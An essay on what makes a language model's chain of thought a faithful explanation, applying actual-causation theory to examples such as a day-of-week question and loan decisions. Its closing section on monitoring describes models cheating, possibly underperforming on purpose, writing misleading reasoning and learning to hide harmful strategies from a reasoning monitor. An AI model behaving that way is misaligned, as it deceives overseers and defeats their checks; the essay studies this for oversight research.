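A chain of thought has to leave out most of the computation behind it, and a complete record would be a worse explanation. A coarse sentence is proportionate if the details it leaves out could have been different without changing the answer. "I added the three sides" doesn't mention the order of addition, but any order gives 30. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it computed 36 + 59, "I added the two numbers" would have been true, but it included a false detail about carrying the one.

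A sentence in a model's reasoning can be too coarse to serve as a cause if it covers two processes that would have led to different answers. Suppose a model writes "I checked the calculation". It may have recomputed the sum, in which case it would probably have caught an error, or it may write that sentence after any calculation, right or wrong. A reader will assume that it recomputed the sum. A researcher can test this by inserting an error before the sentence and seeing whether the model corrects it.

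A prompt's influence can also be described at different levels of detail. Suppose a model adopts any answer the user proposes, and it answers B after a user who is a professor suggests B. "Something in your message led me to B" is too general, like "coloured", because it doesn't separate a suggestion from evidence. "A professor suggested B" is too specific, like "scarlet", because a student's suggestion would have had the same effect. "You suggested B" is proportionate. A test that only checks whether the hint is mentioned would also accept "A professor suggested B", even though that explanation could lead a reader to think the model defers only to experts.

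In conversation, a speaker may leave out part of a cause to be brief. Harding and colleagues give the example of Bob, who finds his milk gone. Two roommates each drank some, and either alone could have drunk enough for him to notice. Naming both is more useful to Bob, but a speaker may name only one if the longer answer takes too much effort. The paper makes a similar point about the pigeon. If it pecks only at scarlet and blue, a speaker may just say "scarlet", because no single word covers both colours, and a sensible listener will not rule out blue.

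These inferences assume that the speaker chose words to inform the listener. A chain of thought serves partly as input to the model's later steps, so a reader who treats it as a considered answer to "why?" can infer too much from what it omits.

The right level of detail also depends on what the reader wants to do. A pupil checking the perimeter needs only "I added the three sides". An engineer assessing whether the model can handle unfamiliar triangles also needs to know whether it calculated the 13 or remembered it.

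## What a definition of faithfulness has to specify

Researchers who agree that a faithful explanation correctly reports what led to an answer can still disagree about difficult cases, because they haven't agreed on what "led to" means. Barez and colleagues give one of the more detailed definitions for chains of thought. They require the text to be a correct causal abstraction of the computation, which they break down into four criteria. Each step must be *causally relevant*, so replacing it with its logical negation must change the answer. The answer must *causally depend* on the reasoning. The reasoning must be *complete*, so it must disclose every critical cause but need not disclose every internal computation. And it should be *sound* by the usual standards, such as those of logic or law.

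They qualify the last criterion because a model can reason incorrectly, yet they also call the four criteria jointly necessary. The qualification seems right, because if a model makes an arithmetic mistake, writes it down and gives a wrong answer as a result, the text is an accurate account of what led to the answer.

The relevance criterion is more problematic because the negation test is a but-for test applied to one step. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still answers 12 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning about √144. They attribute such results to redundant pathways and conclude that the affected steps fail the criterion. But the criterion rejects the step even in cases where it helped cause the answer. If the model took 12 from the written step and would otherwise have recalled it, the step was a preempting cause. If the step and the memory both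 contributed, the step was part of a cause.

The relevance requirement conflicts with completeness. If two pathways were each enough on their own to produce the answer, an explanation fails on relevance if it names them and on completeness if it omits them, so no explanation can meet both requirements. The necessity requirement of Jia and colleagues has a similar effect.

### What the listener already knows

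Halpern and Pearl define explanation separately from causation and make it relative to a listener. Let 𝒦 be the set of situations that the listener considers possible. Then *X* = *x* explains an outcome if it meets four conditions:

1. The outcome happens in every situation in 𝒦, so the listener already accepts that it happened.
2. In every situation in 𝒦 where *X* = *x* holds, it includes an actual cause of the outcome.
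3. No smaller part of *X* = *x* meets the second condition.
4. *X* = *x* holds in some of these situations and not in others, so it tells the listener something new.

Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a forest, and the listener thinks that lightning or a campfire could also have started the fire. If the fire needed both matches, each arsonist was a cause, but naming only one doesn't explain the fire, because the listener would still ask who the accomplice was. If either match was enough, naming one arsonist is a full explanation, even though the other was also a cause. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) uses a later version of the definition, under which lightning and a match likewise each explain a forest fire relative to one set of beliefs, but only the two together explain it relative to another.

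Halpern and Pearl borrow another example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. Someone who already knows that Mr Johansson worked with asbestos for years won't accept that fact as an explanation of his lung cancer, but may accept an account of how asbestos causes cancer. Similarly, the reader of a chain of thought already knows what the steps say, but not whether they produced the answer. For this reader, an explanation has to include part of the causal model, such as "the model copied its answer from the last line".

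The definition needs a truth requirement before it can serve as a definition of faithfulness. It refers only to what the listener considers possible, so a false explanation can meet all four conditions. This makes it closer to a definition of plausibility than of faithfulness. Halpern and Pearl note that a truth requirement is easy to add.

They also allow partial explanations. If Victoria has a tan, "she went to the Canary Islands" explains it only if it was sunny there. The goodness of this explanation is the probability that it works, given that it is true:

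goodness = Pr(*X* = *x* is a cause of the outcome, or includes one | *X* = *x*)

If the listener thinks there is a 90% chance that Victoria had sun on her trip, the goodness of that explanation is 0.9. A researcher could score "the model followed its written steps" in the same way, but the score would measure how confident the researcher is that the model followed them, not how much of the answer came from the steps.

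### Explanations as guides to action

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, starts from what people can do with an explanation. In his main example, a bank grants a loan if

income + 5 × savings > 225,000

and savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and gets the loan. If the bank says only that this income and deposit are enough, the applicant may spend 20,000 of the savings and then be refused. A *sufficient explanation* therefore gives the values that guarantee the outcome and also lists the variables that nobody may interfere with, in this case savings.

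A *counterfactual explanation* reports what would have changed the outcome. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. The applicant would have needed an income of just over 100,000 if savings stayed fixed, but just over 85,000 if savings rose with income. Both statements are true and differ only in what is held fixed, so Beckers requires the explanation to include its witness, which specifies what is held fixed.

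Actual causes fall between these two kinds of explanation. For Beckers, a cause is part of a minimal sufficient explanation, and its alternative value would not have made that explanation better. If a fire sets off sprinklers that save a building, the fire guarantees the building's survival as long as the sprinklers work. Without the fire, the building would have been guaranteed to survive whether or not the sprinklers worked, so the fire is not a cause of its survival.

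Associational measures can't show whether a model copied a number from its reasoning or recalled it, since the number is the same in both cases. They are therefore inadequate for judging faithfulness, which requires a causal model of the network. Beckers's definitions apply directly to the network, although Beckers means them for advice about the world and considers associational measures adequate for explaining a model's own behaviour.

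### Four choices to make first

Suppose someone asks a model which day of the week 20 July 1969 was. The model writes that 1 January 1969 was a Wednesday, that 20 July came 200 days later, and that 200 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7, so the answer is Sunday. It may also have stored the fact that the first Moon landing, which happened on that date, was on a Sunday. A definition of faithfulness has to specify four things before anyone can test an explanation of this answer.

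A definition of faithfulness has to specify the *variables*. A causal model of this case needs one variable for the written working, another for the remembered day, and something that differs depending on whether the working or the memory is used. Treating each line of the working as a separate variable allows finer claims, but also makes it more likely that the other lines can compensate for losing any one line.

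The *contrast* is the answer that the explanation has to rule out. The remainder of 4 explains why the model answered Sunday rather than Monday, while the word "day" in the question explains why it answered Sunday rather than "summer". *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adds the contrast to Halpern and Pearl's definition by replacing ordinary causes with contrastive ones.

The *permitted witnesses* determine which routes a test can reveal. In an example from *Causality Without Causal Models*, a lender's decision depends on an applicant's gender in two ways, through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the applicant is. Holding perceived reliability at its actual value isolates the influence through salary. Similarly, a researcher can isolate the influence of the written working by holding memory's contribution at its actual value. A definition should also specify whether witnesses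 may take values that never occurred, because this determines whether each of two sufficient causes counts as a cause or only as part of one.

The last choice is the *notion of cause*, and the right choice can depend on why someone is asking. Beckers describes a hiring process in which Billy rejects every religious applicant and Cindy rejects all the others, so nobody gets the job. The equations are the same as for the switch with two circuits, and most people don't count that switch as a cause. Yet Beckers counts a religious applicant's religion as a cause of the rejection, which seems right if the question is whether the applicant was treated fairly. Lee and Bareinboim's definition excludes switches, so it doesn't count the applicant's religion as a cause. Someone auditing a model for discrimination should probably use a definition that counts switches, but that definition is probably wrong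 for someone asking what made the answer Sunday.

### Conditions for a faithful explanation

With those choices made, an explanation of one answer is faithful if it meets these conditions:

1. Every factor it cites as a cause was an actual cause of the answer, or part of one.
2. The route it describes is the one that operated.
3. It leaves out no cause that the listener needs.
4. It describes the causes in proportionate detail.

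The first two conditions hold or fail for a given run regardless of who hears the explanation, but the other two depend on the listener. An explanation that fails those can mislead without containing a false statement. A single score would not show which condition failed.

The second condition covers sentences that only announce a method, such as "I'll count from 1 January". Such a sentence can describe the route correctly even if it is only a switch. The condition also rules out combining true causal links into a false claim, such as "the boulder saved the hiker".

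To test the conditions on the date question, let *R* = 1 if the written working leads to Sunday, *L* = 1 if the network has memorized Sunday as the answer, and *A* = 1 if the model answers Sunday. Suppose the working and the memorized answer both influenced the model's answer, and either alone was enough to produce it, so *A* = *R* ∨ *L*.

| Explanation | Real causes? | Right route? | Nothing needed missing? | Right detail? |
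|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I counted forward from 1 January" | yes | yes | depends on the listener | yes |
| "I counted forward, and I also remembered the Moon landing" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "I remembered the Moon landing and counted only to check it" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "I used what I know about dates" | yes | yes | yes | too coarse |
| "I looked at a calendar for 1969" | no | no | no | – |

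The first explanation is enough for a pupil who wants to see how to find the day. But it would mislead an examiner who takes the right answer as evidence that the working was right, because the model would have answered Sunday even if the count had gone wrong.

Negating the working or removing the memory would leave the answer as Sunday, so none of these explanations passes the negation test of Barez and colleagues.

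Now suppose the model took its answer from the working, and would have used the memory only if the working had failed. The text, the answer and the results of both removals are the same as before, but the best explanation is different. "I counted forward" now meets all the conditions, and the explanation that adds the Moon landing fails the first condition, because the memory had no effect. If the model ignored its working and only recalled the answer, both explanations fail.

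In the second case, "I counted forward" would still mislead the examiner, even though it omits no cause. A faithful explanation reports what led to the answer, but this examiner also needs to know what would have happened otherwise. That is a different fact about the model, and establishing it requires a separate test.

### Which causes may be left out

Any answer has too many causes to list in a readable explanation. For instance, the model wouldn't have answered "Sunday" without electricity. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) rank a cause higher if the situation without it would be more normal. A fire needs both a lit match and oxygen, but people cite the match because a room without a lit match is more normal than one without oxygen. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, they might cite the oxygen instead.

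"Normal" can mean usual or permitted. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, people read about a receptionist who runs out of pens after an administrative assistant and a professor each take one. Assistants are allowed to take pens, but professors are not. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the claim that the professor caused the problem at 2.2 on average and the same claim about the assistant at −1.2, although the problem depended equally on both. A later replication found a smaller difference in the same direction.

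Halpern and Hitchcock put the ordering into the definition of actual cause. They accept that this makes actual causation partly subjective, but reply that the causal model is objective, since anyone can test its equations by intervening. David Lewis and Ned Hall preferred to separate what the causes are from which ones to mention.

For faithfulness, it works better to use the ordering only to decide what an explanation may omit. Two people can then agree on the causes even if they argue about the omissions. If the ordering is used to help decide what counts as a cause, they could run the same interventions on the same network and disagree about whether an explanation is false.

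The normality ordering can then compare prompts, which people can judge, instead of combinations of activations, whose normality they can't judge. A prompt with no suggested answer is normal, so a suggestion that changed the answer is a good cause and the explanation should mention it. The answer also depends on the computer having electricity, but the explanation needn't mention electricity, because a computer without it is abnormal, as is a room without oxygen.

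Frequency would be a poor guide to what is normal. Suppose nearly all users state an opinion and the model usually adopts it. A prompt without an opinion is then unusual, and an ordering based on frequency would let the explanation omit the opinion that decided the answer. An ordering based on how the model is supposed to work would not allow this omission if its developers want it to answer from the evidence. Halpern and Hitchcock allow both kinds of ordering and say that people can defend or criticise the choice on rational grounds. A definition of faithfulness that permits omissions therefore has to specify which kind it uses.

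### The cost of checking

The number of possible witnesses grows quickly with the number of variables. Even a small causal model with 20 variables has 2¹⁸ = 262,144 sets of other variables to consider for each candidate cause.

Lee and Bareinboim reduce the computation their definition requires with an algorithm that stores and reuses results for intermediate variables. Its running time grows with the square of the number of variables if no variable has many direct inputs and no path is long. They ran it on random causal models with up to 20 variables. Transformers don't fit the assumption of few direct inputs, because each component reads the sum of the outputs of earlier layers. In GPT-2 small, an attention head in the last layer can receive input from all 132 heads in earlier layers.

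*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* replaces the search for a witness that reveals a dependence with sampling. Its method, *probabilistic causal impact*, draws witnesses at random and averages over them to give a graded score. The main example is Alice, a woman with bad credit who applies to a bank that rejects all women and checks only men's credit. A man with her credit would also have been rejected, and so would a woman with good credit, so neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test. If we hold fixed that she didn't fail a credit check, she would have got the loan as a man, which makes her gender the cause. SHAP, a widely used method for scoring input features, divides the responsibility about equally between gender and credit. The new method ranks gender first when it uses witnesses, but ranks credit above gender without them.

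On a synthetic model that included overdetermination and preemption, the method agreed with the theory of actual causation in all ten checks. It also worked within 60 minutes on inexpensive hardware for problems too large for an exact search. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause by Halpern's definition. But sampling can miss a rare witness, and in the worst case finding one takes as long as an exact search. The method also needs a causal model that can simulate counterfactuals. This is less of an obstacle for a neural network than for most systems, because the network can serve as its own model.

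Interpretability researchers don't yet seem to have a standard tool for identifying actual causes. *Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)* describes a planned test that would identify the actual causes of GPT-2's output on individual prompts, but in May 2026 the script was still a stub. To avoid an exponential search, the test would disable every component except the candidate, then restore the others until the output depends on the candidate. This could wrongly count an idle backup as a cause, because disabling the main component turns the backup on. The page's version of the definition has the same weakness because it leaves out Halpern and Pearl's check (b), which excludes Billy's throw as a cause.

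Some of the conditions take much less computation to check than others. An explanation that names a cause and a route also suggests which witness to try, and a few runs may be enough to confirm it. Showing that no needed cause is missing takes far more computation, because the missing cause could be anywhere in the network. A researcher could reasonably report that an explanation passed the first two conditions and that the third remains open.

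### When informative reasoning is enough

People who oversee models may not need any of this. In its post *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR agrees that nobody should take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but objects to the conclusion that the text is useless for monitoring. In METR's view, a developer only needs the text to contain enough information to monitor the model in practice.

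METR gave models questions that they couldn't feasibly answer without a clue, and tested whether an automated monitor could detect from the reasoning that a model was using one. The main result, reported in METR's *Progress Report* (2025), is that if a model needed its chain of thought to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough information for the monitor to detect that use. Monitoring was also more reliable when the reasoning was more complex.

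The causal structure helps to explain this result. If a model can't use a clue without writing, the clue can affect the answer only through the text. The result therefore doesn't extend to clues that a model can use without writing, such as a professor's opinion, and models often fail to mention those clues. As models get better at working things out internally, fewer clues will require written reasoning.

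Text can be informative without being faithful. Suppose a model spends ten lines decoding a clue, writes that it will ignore the clue, and then gives the answer the clue gave. A monitor would easily detect the clue, but the text misreports what decided the answer.

Informative text is enough for screening large numbers of runs. METR used an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. This conclusion needs a stronger assumption, since the absence of suspicious text supports it only if the model couldn't deliberately underperform without writing about it. Training can also undermine monitoring. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers rewarded a model partly on what a monitor found in its reasoning, and the model learned to write harmless-looking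 text while still pursuing harmful strategies.

Faithfulness also matters less when readers can check the reasoning themselves. A valid proof is valid however the model found it. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases and then justifies it with textbook knowledge. The justification can help a doctor verify the diagnosis, but it may also hide the model's systematic errors.

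Explaining one decision to the person it affects requires more. If a model rejected Alice's application and wrote that her credit was the reason, she might spend years improving it and be rejected again. An engineer trying to remove the bias would look in the wrong place. Many researchers already rely on chains of thought for purposes like these. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought reasoning and found that 217 used a method or made a safety argument that works only if the text reflects the model's computation. Among the papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.
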